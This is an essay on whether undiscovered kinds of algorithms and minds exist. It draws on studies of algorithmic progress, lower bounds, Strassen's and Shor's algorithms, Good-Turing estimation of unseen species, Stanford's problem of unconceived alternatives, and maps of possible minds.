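Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computing, such as cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics, about one per area for each decade since the 1960s. They listed the problems the textbooks treated as important, then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve them. They grouped the algorithms for each problem into a "family", which gave 113 families with an average of eight algorithms each. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with input size.

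One family solves the maximum subarray problem, which can be pictured as searching a list of a shop's daily profits and losses for the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The obvious method adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for n days. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally n. The last method goes through the list once and tracks the best total for a run ending on each day, which is either that day's profit alone or that day's profit added to the previous day's best. For a million days, it takes about a million steps instead of a billion billion. No method can take fundamentally fewer steps, because any method has to read the whole list.

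Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time method with a polynomial-time one. For inputs of a million items, 30% of families had improved faster than computer hardware, and for inputs of a billion, 43% had. Progress has slowed. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a thesis from the same group, reports that about a third of the known families improved in the 1970s, but only 7% did in the 2010s.

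A family might not improve because its first algorithm was already the best possible, because the problem is too hard, or because few people tried. Few people have tried to reduce memory use. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 80% of 118 families had never improved their memory use, but also that only 14% of the papers introducing algorithms had worked out how much memory they need. There may not be much left to gain, since for 84% of the families the best method needs no more working memory than the input does. Still, Rome and colleagues list ten families where they expect progress once researchers pay attention to memory.

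### What it means for a problem to be finished

A problem is finished when someone has proved a lower bound that matches the best known algorithm. The standard example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Three items can be in six different orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and sorting three items takes at least three comparisons in the worst case. In general, n items have n! = 1 × 2 × … × n orders, so the worst case takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is roughly n log₂ n. For 1,000 items, the bound is 8,530 comparisons.

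No mind could sort by comparison much better than merge sort, which dates from the 1940s. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. For 1,000 items it needs at most 8,977 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

Liu looked for lower bounds for all 113 families and judged 64% of them finished in this sense, apart from constant factors, and another 15% very close. This is probably the best statistical evidence for the mapped view, but it has several weaknesses.

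About 15% of the bounds depended on a conjecture, either P ≠ NP or a strict version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both the strict and ordinary versions of that hypothesis were disproved in October 2026. Liu had relied on the strict version to count edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another, as finished at n² steps. The n² method may still be the best, but that proof no longer applies. Liu's list also gives an n² bound for maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network of pipes. In 2022 Li Chen and colleagues found a method that takes barely more time than reading the network, so the bound can't have been right for the ordinary version of the problem. Liu also counted the hardest problems, such as the travelling salesman's, as finished at exponential time, although P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial time,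 and many running times lie between the two.

Many other bounds are trivial, meaning that they follow just from the need to read the input. Where a trivial bound matches the best algorithm, as it does for the maximum subarray, no algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor. Where it doesn't, there is usually no better bound because such proofs are so hard. Until November 2026, nobody had shown that problems of this kind need circuits of ordinary logic gates whose size grows faster than the input. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the first such proof, for checking whether all the items in a list are different, was a step in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, and that two outside mathematicians had to point it out.

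Even tiny cases can be hard to settle. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) describes a computer search in which finding a good method no longer took much work, but proving that none was better took 100 to 300 times as much work for each extra item. No one yet knows whether 28 comparisons are enough to find the median of 16 items.

A lower bound also holds only for methods that follow certain rules. A teacher with 1,000 exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can sort them without comparing any two, by putting them in 101 piles, one for each mark. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sorting by comparisons, but someone who knew only the theorem might not think to look for this method. The most surprising discoveries could come from changing the rules, and we can't tell from a list of finished problems how often that will happen.

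Textbooks are also a biased sample. As Liu acknowledges, textbook problems are likely to be well studied already. The survey can't include problems that nobody has thought to pose.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

If a matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). This seems to require eight multiplications, and Volker Strassen was reportedly trying to prove that it does. In 1969 Strassen published a method that uses seven:

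- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry, for example, is p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, because the ah terms cancel. The bottom left entry is p₂ + p₄, the top left is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, and the bottom right is p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the saving can be repeated. The letters can themselves stand for matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into quarters, cut those into quarters, and so on, saving an eighth each time. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, which allows ten rounds of cutting, the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million.

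Hardly anyone had expected Strassen's discovery, but its parts were familiar. Anatoly Karatsuba had found a similar trick for long multiplication in 1960, after Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, had conjectured that nothing could beat the school method by much. Multiplying 10a + b by 10c + d requires ac, bd and ad + bc, which seems to take four multiplications. But ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three are enough. Strassen's method was a new combination of additions, subtractions and repeated splitting into smaller parts. It was hard to find, but a competent student can check it in ten minutes.

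Researchers slowly lowered Strassen's exponent for matrix multiplication from 2.81 to about 2.371 by 2024, and OpenAI's models then found the exact value, 2.25. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n × n matrices of any size. For 1,024 rows that is about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. The theorem about the exponent doesn't settle whether a much better method exists for matrices of ordinary size.

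### Quantum computing

Each cell of a Turing machine's tape holds one symbol at a time. In 1985 David Deutsch described a universal computer based on quantum mechanics. A quantum bit has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and the square of each amplitude gives the probability of reading that value. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel.

Deutsch gave a small example of what this makes possible. Suppose a slow program f turns a 0 or a 1 into a 0 or a 1, and someone wants to know whether f(0) and f(1) are the same. An ordinary computer has to run f twice. In the modern version of Deutsch's method, a quantum computer does the following:

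1. Set both amplitudes to 1/√2.
2. Run f once, in such a way that the amplitude of each input for which f gives 1 changes sign.
3. Replace the amplitudes x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2.

If f(0) and f(1) are the same, x and y are equal after step 2, so the second amplitude becomes zero and the computer is certain to read 0. If f(0) and f(1) differ, the first amplitude becomes zero and the computer is certain to read 1. One run of f is enough to tell whether the two values are the same, though it doesn't reveal what either value is.

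In 1994, Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring, which was a much better reason to build a quantum computer than saving one run of one program. Mathematicians already knew that one can factor a number by finding how many steps a certain sequence takes to repeat. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the sequence repeats every four steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. (Sometimes this fails, and one has to start again with a number other than 7.) For a number of 600 digits, the cycle is far too long for any computer to step through. Shor's algorithm works with amplitudes for a huge number of powers at once and combines them so that they cancel except at values that reveal the length of the cycle.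 The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits.

A quantum computer can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, so Shor's algorithm changed only how fast numbers can be factored. It may not have changed even that, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to do this. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) traces them to a post by Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had undisclosed results about breaking codes. Aaronson then rejected the rumour of a practical, polynomial-time factoring method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's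 algorithm on the numbers used in real codes.

Quantum computing is the best historical example of a new region of algorithm design. No earlier algorithm used anything like cancelling amplitudes, and you could not have learned of them from even a perfect survey of the textbooks of 1980. (Sherry and Thompson still leave out quantum algorithms because they say the hardware isn't available.) Yet physicists had known the mathematics of amplitudes since the 1920s, and Turing's paper appeared in 1936. Nobody seriously combined the two for half a century, mainly because computer scientists did not think of computation as part of physics.

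Quantum computers also add less to algorithm design than people often suppose. Aaronson's blog carries a permanent warning that they won't solve hard problems by trying all the answers in parallel. For blind search, a quantum computer can at best cut the number of steps to roughly its square root. In the room with 100 switches, it would need about 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, which would take 13 days at a billion steps a second. That is much faster than trying every combination in turn, but elimination on an ordinary computer is still far faster.

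### Fifty years of believing in the wrong limit

A computation that takes t steps can use at most about t cells of memory, because writing in a cell takes at least one step. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that another program can always get the same result with about t / log t cells, a bound that nobody improved for fifty years. For a trillion steps, this reduces the memory from a trillion cells to about 25 billion, ignoring constant factors.

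Then Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that about √(t log t) cells are enough for a computation of t steps, or roughly 6 million cells for a trillion steps. The theorem covers Turing machines with several tapes, and Williams doesn't know how to extend it to all computers that can jump straight to any place in memory. The simulation also saves no money, because it repeats so much work that it would be far too slow to be practical.

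The proof divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block's result depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the whole computation can be drawn as a tree with the final answer at the root. The tree has about t/b levels. The obvious method of computing the root stores about b bits for each level, which again adds up to about t bits. The proof instead uses a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz found in 2024, which needs far less memory because intermediate results can share the same space.

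The idea that makes sharing possible is easiest to see with two numbers. Suppose two memory cells already hold p and q, which another part of the program needs, and there is no room to store x and y separately. One can still add x to the first cell and y to the second, and later take them away again. Whatever p and q are,

(p + x)(q + y) − (p + x)q − p(q + y) + pq = xy

so the program can collect the product xy one term at a time, then leave the two cells as it found them.

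Williams calls the theorem "very surprising". Researchers had commonly believed for decades that nothing like it was possible, and some had proved theorems that assumed as much. Tree evaluation was one of the problems they had proposed as needing a lot of memory. But the proof is a new combination of existing ideas. The blocks come from the 1975 paper, the trees from Cook and Mertz, and the formula above from work on simple programs around 1990. Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman had already proved a square-root bound for single-tape machines in 1968.

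All three surprises depend on cancellation. Strassen adds terms that later disappear, Shor's amplitudes cancel except where they are useful, and Cook and Mertz cancel the effect of whatever was already in memory. Experts who understood cancellation still believed in limits that weren't there, for fifty years in the case of memory. So although someone who holds the mapped view can fairly say that cancellation is an old idea, knowing the parts is a poor guide to what people can build from them. Whether a new combination counts as a new kind of problem solving is partly a matter of definition, since every algorithm combines a few elementary operations. The dispute depends more on whether some combinations give a mind that has them a large advantage at many tasks rather than one.

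### The algorithms behind AI

The methods people use to build AI are more relevant to that question than factoring and memory bounds. An earlier study estimated that, because of better algorithms, developers in 2023 needed only about 1/22,000 of the computing that a language model with the same performance would have taken in 2012. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this improvement in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

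Researchers took a small modern language model and replaced its improvements with older versions, one at a time, measuring how much more computing it needed to predict text as accurately. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects gives a 21.7-fold gain over the older design, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9-fold.

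The rest had to come from somewhere, so they trained models of different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, lets the model refer directly to any earlier word. As the models grew, the transformer's advantage grew with them, from 7.9 times at a low level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated the following gains:

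| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

Together these gains multiply to about 3,360 times. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the first two changes combined for 88%, measured by logarithms because the gains multiply. The second change corrected a mistake in how researchers divided extra computing. They had followed a 2020 rule that put too much into bigger models and too little into more data, until a 2022 study showed that the two should grow equally.

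These estimates extrapolate from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers to the leading models of 2023, which had hundreds of billions. Gundlach and colleagues also say that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so the true gap between them may be smaller. The estimates leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and the study doesn't cover the reasoning models that appeared after 2023 or changes that make a model more useful without reducing the computation needed to train it. Even so, the estimates would have to be far off for the gains to have come from many equal changes rather than one dominant one.

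The transformer was another new combination. Its main component, attention, dates from 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation program that read one word at a time. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, kept attention and dropped most of the rest of that program's design.

### Many small tools or a few large insights

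The economist Robin Hanson has long argued, notably in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a mind is powerful mainly because it has many specific tools and a lot of knowledge, rather than because of any single principle. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about how to think could make an enormous difference.

If Hanson is right, people are almost certainly missing a huge number of tools, but no single one matters much. A future mind with ten thousand unfamiliar tools would be better than people at ten thousand things, and people could copy the tools one by one. So most of solution space could be unexplored without containing a new kind of mind. The opposing view, that a few insights account for most of a mind's ability, is harder to match with one side of the dispute. People may already have all of those insights, which is the mapped view, or they may lack one that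 would make a very large difference. We can't tell which by counting the insights people have.

The record of progress gives each view some support. In a 2013 study of areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace found that better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps that form a fairly smooth curve, as Hanson would expect. Sherry and Thompson found that progress on exactly defined problems came in large, infrequent jumps, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains in language models over a decade to one change of design. Shor's algorithm fits neither pattern well, because it is a very large insight that helps with a small set of problems. That is a reason not to assume that a deep enough idea will help with everything.

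Hanson and Yudkowsky could also both be right, Hanson about what a mind contains and Yudkowsky about how to get one. A few insights account for most of a transformer's learning efficiency, but much of what it learns may well be a large collection of specific tools, for French verbs, chess openings, tax forms and so on. If so, a new kind of mind would require a better way of acquiring tools, because having more tools would only be a difference in degree.

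Hanson has also suggested why people might have missed such a thing. In a post on Overcoming Bias about why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, Hanson proposes that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore until computers get faster. The transformer fits this explanation, since its advantage at small sizes was modest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, in which case other conditions might have led them to different ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, so they could already have tested and rejected such an algorithm.

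## How to reason about possibilities no one has thought of

Nobody can list the algorithms that researchers have missed. Ecologists can't list the beetles they have missed either, but they can estimate fairly well how many there are. There are several ways to infer the unseen from the seen, and each assumes something about how the two are related. That assumption is often reasonable for beetles in a forest, but it needs much more justification for kinds of mind.

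### Kinds that turn up only once

The best-understood method, which comes from codebreaking, estimates the chance that the next draw from a source will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws so far. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked together during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953.

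Suppose a historian lists 400 solved problems along with the main technique that solved each one, and 24 of the techniques appear only once. The chance that the next solution will use a technique that isn't on the list can be estimated as 24/400, or about 6%. If we pick one of the 400 problems at random and pretend it is still unsolved, its technique is missing from the other 399 only if none of them used it, which is true for 24 of the 400 problems. If the next problem is like these, it should be about as likely to need a new technique.

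The method does well on Shakespeare. The known works contain 884,647 words, and 14,376 different words appear in them just once, so about 1.6% of the words in any new work should be ones Shakespeare had not used before. In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor attributed a neglected poem of 429 words to Shakespeare. The method predicts seven new words in a text of that length, and the poem has nine. (Many scholars doubt the attribution, which rather spoils the test.)

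Estimating how many kinds remain unseen is harder than estimating how likely the next one observed is to be new, because any number of extremely rare kinds could exist. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) cites a 1976 analysis by Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted that found Shakespeare probably knew at least 35,000 words that never appear in his works. It also warns that people easily mistake what they haven't seen for what doesn't exist.

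A sample of 400 problems is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any source, however odd. With N draws, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 400 problems and 95% confidence, this comes to 26 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 32%. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual error would more likely be a point or two. But guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 257,000 problems.

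The estimate also depends on what the historian counts as one technique. If every algorithm is its own technique, nearly all of them appear once and the estimate is close to 100%. If Strassen's method and Shor's both count as "cancellation", the estimate may be close to zero. People therefore have to agree on what counts as a kind of method before they can calculate how likely a new kind is.

### What the sampler can't reach

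In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which one program (the fuzzer) feeds another millions of randomly altered inputs to find any that make it crash. The "species" are the different paths that inputs take through the code. In a test on a library that reads image files, the fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours, and 447 paths had turned up only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours it was about 1 in 1.3 million. Testers had previously relied on the time since the last new path appeared, which could change ten-thousandfold within seconds.

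Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, using a formula from ecology that adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. This gave about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392. The first estimate was above that count and the second below it, but both would have been useful to someone deciding whether to keep testing.

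Most forecasts of how much of the code the tests would cover were within a percentage point of the true figure. The worst error came ten minutes into the run, when the tests had covered 70.5% of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the true figure was 83.3%. This fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that reached new code, so a single find can change what it tries next. A discovery can also change what researchers try next. After Shor's algorithm, many more people looked for quantum algorithms, and a forecast based on the number of techniques known in 1993 would have missed what they found.

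According to a footnote in Böhme's paper, all the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files with its methods of altering them. If half of the program runs only after a command that the fuzzer never issues, that half would still be untested after a century of fuzzing, even if the estimated chance of finding a new path had fallen almost to zero.

For algorithms, the sampler is the human research community, whose members read similar textbooks and work on problems that people thought to pose. The historian's 6% is a forecast of what this community will find if it carries on as before. It gives no information about methods the community would never come up with. The unexplored-space view depends most on those methods, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with it.

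Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that generate ideas, check them and retrain on those that pass. They show that Good-Turing estimation measures the variety in a system's current output, not its chance of making a valid discovery. A system that printed a different piece of nonsense each time would score close to 100%. In their model, retraining makes the system more likely to produce ideas like the ones it has already accepted. If the odds of it producing an accepted idea rather than a particular undiscovered one double every round, they grow about a millionfold in 20 rounds. Pulling the system back towards its original state each round prevents this, but doesn't enable it to produce an idea whose initial probability was zero. A research community that teaches its students mainly from past successes might narrow its range of ideas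 in the same way.

Slow progress is poor evidence that few discoveries remain. Avestimehr and colleagues consider the common pattern in which a few discoveries are easy and the many others get steadily harder. The total effort needed to make D different discoveries then grows like D^α for some α greater than 1. If α is 2, the second thousand discoveries take three times as much effort as the first thousand, even if the number of possible discoveries is unlimited. So although textbook algorithms now improve less often than they did in the 1970s, there may still be infinitely many good ones to find.

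Extrapolating far beyond the sample is risky. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of the method to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its answers, extrapolating from 100,000 queries to 10 million. This version caps the predicted total at a certain multiple of what has already appeared, so it could not reveal a vast unseen region even if one existed.

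### A billion limited species

Wolpert, who suspects that some concepts are closed to human minds, also has a statistical argument that draws on the rest of biology. No other species can understand all of physical reality, since none can understand even the parts that humans do. The one doubtful case is our own. Wolpert treats the other species as data and applies Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in all n of n trials, and we knew nothing about its probability beforehand, the rule gives a chance of

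(n + 1) / (n + 2)

that it will happen in the next trial. After ten heads from a coin that might be biased in any way, for example, the chance of another head is 11/12. Billions of species have lived on Earth. With n equal to a billion, the chance that humans are *not* limited comes out at about one in a billion.

But suppose an observer had studied a billion species before humans appeared and found that none did science. The same rule would have given odds of a billion to one against humans doing science, and the observer would have been wrong.

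Even with only 20 independent trials, the rule gives a 95% chance that humans are limited, so it wouldn't help to count beetles as fewer trials because they are all related. The problem is that the rule treats humans as a typical species, when we ask about humans because they are unlike the others. Humans also set the test. We know the other species are limited because they can't understand human science, and only humans pass. The other species' failure doesn't tell us how humans would do on a harder test.

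The rule does better with a vaguer question. After n failures, it gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials will all fail too. So after a billion species without science, it gives almost no chance that the next species will do science, but an even chance that at least one of the next billion will. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) draws the same distinction between the next case and any of many later cases for AI. Many designs have gone beyond earlier ones without setting off runaway self-improvement, so Yudkowsky gives the next one much less than an even chance of doing so, but a much higher chance that some design will within a few decades. Similarly, a rule that is nearly useless for judging humans might be reasonable for judging whether some future species or machine will have abilities that no present one has.

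Wolpert also argues that, except during mass extinctions, the set of all mental abilities found on Earth has never shrunk. Senses, memory and planning all appeared and stayed. If the trend continues, future organisms will have kinds of mental ability that nothing alive today has. Wolpert expects some of these abilities to arise when individuals merge into larger units, as single cells did when they formed animals.

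This argument doesn't depend on humans being typical. However, a set that never shrinks can still stop growing. The number of continents on European maps rose for centuries, then stopped rising because there were no more to find. Wolpert's trend shows that new abilities were still evolving when humans appeared. It can't show whether further abilities are possible beyond those of humans, who can build their own tools for thinking.

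### Theories that scientists failed to think of

Scientists often argue by elimination. They list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one left. This is reliable only if the list contains every serious candidate. The philosopher Kyle Stanford examines this problem by comparing past scientists with later ones. Konstantinou (2022), in the seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's worry about arguing by elimination: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

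Stanford argues from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the lists have usually been incomplete. In 1868, for example, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Darwin seems not to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material, which the parent's body carries but doesn't make. Francis Galton proposed something like this within a decade, and it fitted the evidence available in 1868 about as well as Darwin's theory did.

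An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is that most past theories turned out to be false, so present ones probably are too. Stanford's "new induction" is that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, and today's scientists are the same kind of thinkers, so they are probably failing to as well.

Chakravartty (2016) replies that one can believe only those parts of a theory that the evidence supports best. This selective realism is arguably immune to both inductions, since the parts it endorses should survive when someone thinks of a better theory. On this view it hardly matters that scientists also failed to imagine the alternatives, and Chakravartty has called the new induction a "red herring". Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, disagrees, arguing that the failure to imagine alternatives explains *why*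 science falls short when it does, whereas the older induction is only a tally of the failures.

Darwin missed an idea that Galton had soon afterwards, so perhaps individual scientists are poor at imagining alternatives but scientific communities are much better at it. There are also far more scientists now than in 1868, with better instruments and more competition. The term "serious alternative" is also ambiguous. If it covers every theory that would have fitted the evidence, there are always more of them, but if it covers only those that scientists of the time would have found plausible, some of Stanford's examples might not qualify.

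These replies weaken the induction, but I don't think they defeat it, particularly where an argument depends heavily on elimination. Defenders of the mapped view, for example, consider the ways a mind might surpass people, find that each comes down to speed, memory or something else that tools can supply, and conclude that there are no other ways. The argument works only if their list is complete. For fifty years, complexity theorists had a similar list of ways to save memory that left out the one that worked.

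Chakravartty's reply suggests a more careful defense of the mapped view. Some limits on algorithms are theorems, such as the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list, and people can believe them without surveying the alternatives. A defender could be confident about those limits but much less confident that people know all the main forms of problem solving.

Stanford's examples, like the history of numbers, include only ideas that somebody eventually thought of. They are good evidence that there are undiscovered ideas people can understand, but no evidence that there are ideas people can never have.

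### Maps of possible minds

One could also lay out possible minds on a map and look for empty regions. Aaron Sloman suggested some ways to divide up the space of possible minds in a 1984 paper. Yampolskiy lists fifteen of them, such as whether a mind is serial or parallel, whether it moves, whether it can model other minds and whether it can put off pursuing a goal. Fourteen are either/or choices, which makes 2^14 = 16,384 combinations. No one knows how many of these describe a workable mind. Some look pointless, since a mind that pursues every goal immediately has little use for a plan it can revise.

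Yampolskiy, who treats minds as an infinite set of programs, also argues that some minds are too large for a person to understand, because a human mind has only finitely many states and other minds have far more. This follows only if understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states. A litre of air has more states than a brain can represent one by one, but engineers understand air well enough to build pumps.

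Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in *Artificial Fun* that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds, because human minds can run only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. But in an infinite collection, what counts as "most" depends on the order in which the members are listed. In the usual order, one in ten whole numbers is a multiple of ten. If we instead list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 1, then the next nine multiples of ten, then 2, and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but nine in ten are multiples of ten. In the same way, one can list all possible minds so that most are more intelligent than humans, or so that most are less intelligent. Without a reason to prefer one order, such as how easy each mind is to build, counting possible minds can't show that most are more intelligent than ours.

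As Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, admits, we know very little about the space beyond how it is currently populated. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, start from its current population. They place known systems on three maps, each with three axes:

| Map | Axes | Some of the systems on it |
|---|---|---|
| Life without brains | Spatial complexity; computational complexity; role of development | Bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown organs |
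| Brains and machines | Agency; interaction between agents; computational complexity | Ant colonies, people, robot swarms |
| People paired with AI | Complexity of the AI; human control through feedback; depth of exchange | The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, robot vacuum cleaners, large language models |

All three maps have clusters of systems with large gaps between them. On the second map, for example, no system combines a machine's computational complexity with an animal's agency. Solé and colleagues define agency as the degree to which a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist. Artificial systems have high computational complexity but low agency. A bacterium that stops acting soon dies, whereas a chess program can be paused, copied and restarted, and its moves don't affect its survival.

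The gaps can't be measured, because the axes have no units and the systems are placed only relative to one another. The choice of axes is also rather loose. For the third map, the text gives the axes in the table, but the drawing's caption replaces human control with the complexity of the *human*. A gap in one version of the map might not appear in the other.

### Impossible or just unvisited?

Solé and colleagues suggest three causes for the gaps on the map of brainless life: the accidents of evolution, the limits of physics, and the limits of what engineers can currently design. They think most of the gaps are unvisited rather than impossible. How could anyone tell an unvisited gap from an impossible one?

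A law or theorem can sometimes rule out a region of possible designs. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, rule out an animal that runs on perpetual motion. But few regions of mind design conflict with any known law, and "high agency with high computation" is not one of them.

At the other extreme, someone can build something that fills an empty region of the map. Cars have wheels on axles, though no animal does, and a biologist who had studied only animals might have concluded that such wheels were impossible. The top of the map of people and AI, where the exchanges are rich and abstract, was empty for decades until large language models filled it. Hybrids can be an easy way to try this. A slime mould on its own spreads out irregularly, but in a maze with food at two points it settles into a short path between them. According to Solé and colleagues, the maze contains no information about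 the answer and only restricts where the mould can grow, so the mould and the maze together solve a problem that neither solves alone.

When there is neither a proof nor a working example of a kind of mind, one can ask whether any environment or engineering effort would have favored it. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* recommends studying both the possible designs for minds and the requirements that different minds meet, which he calls niches. The absence of a certain combination of abilities is weak evidence against its possibility if no environment has ever rewarded it. The evidence is much stronger if many lineages faced the same need and none met it, or if many well-funded engineers tried and failed in unrelated ways. For most proposed new kinds of mind, the evidence is weak, because no environment rewarded abilities such as considering a thousand variables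 at once, and engineers have been trying for only a few decades.

In *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, Luo and Evans (2026) made a map with actual distances, but of scientific ideas rather than minds. For 19 disciplines, they used a language-processing program to place concepts close together if researchers often use them together. They then looked for holes of increasing complexity: gaps between concepts, empty loops and empty cavities. A paper fills a gap by combining two concepts, a loop by combining three and a cavity by combining four. Papers had filled 73.5% of the gaps, 8.1% of the loops and only 0.2% of the cavities.

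To find out whether the geometry alone explained this, Luo and Evans generated imaginary papers in nine ways. Nearly all filled far fewer holes than real papers did. The exceptions combined nearby concepts and filled about as many. So the pattern seems to arise because researchers mostly join ideas that are already close together. That would be harmless if every good combination of four ideas contained a good pair, because researchers could build it one step at a time. But some combinations may be useless until all four parts are in place, and a step-by-step search would always miss them.

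This is some of the best evidence that large regions of idea space are unvisited. It's weaker evidence that they contain anything worth finding, because most random combinations of four concepts are presumably worthless. In psychology, geology and other fields that study the natural or social world, papers that fill more complex holes are more likely to be highly cited. In mathematics and other formal or design-oriented fields, the advantage shrinks, and on average it is gone once a paper combines four concepts. For computer science, Luo and Evans measured only gaps and loops, but the advantage was already falling. Either complex combinations are worth less in those fields or people there are slower to see their value, and we can't tell which from citations.

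More seriously, no such map can show that an axis is missing. A hole is a missing combination of things already on the map, so it is a known unknown as soon as someone draws it, whereas a missing axis would be an unknown unknown. For example, a map of computers drawn in 1950 with axes for speed, memory and parallelism could have had every region full and still left out quantum computers.

### Picking out the good surprises

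Yudkowsky argues, without relying on a sample or map of the possibilities, that a mind smarter than people, or with much more time to think, might be able to do almost anything. In the section "Returns on Unknown Unknowns" of his paper, he points out that people in the nineteenth century didn't foresee molecular nanotechnology, and that people in the twenty-first century can do things that would look like magic to people in the eleventh. Humans are also incomprehensible to chimpanzees, though the two brains are not very different.

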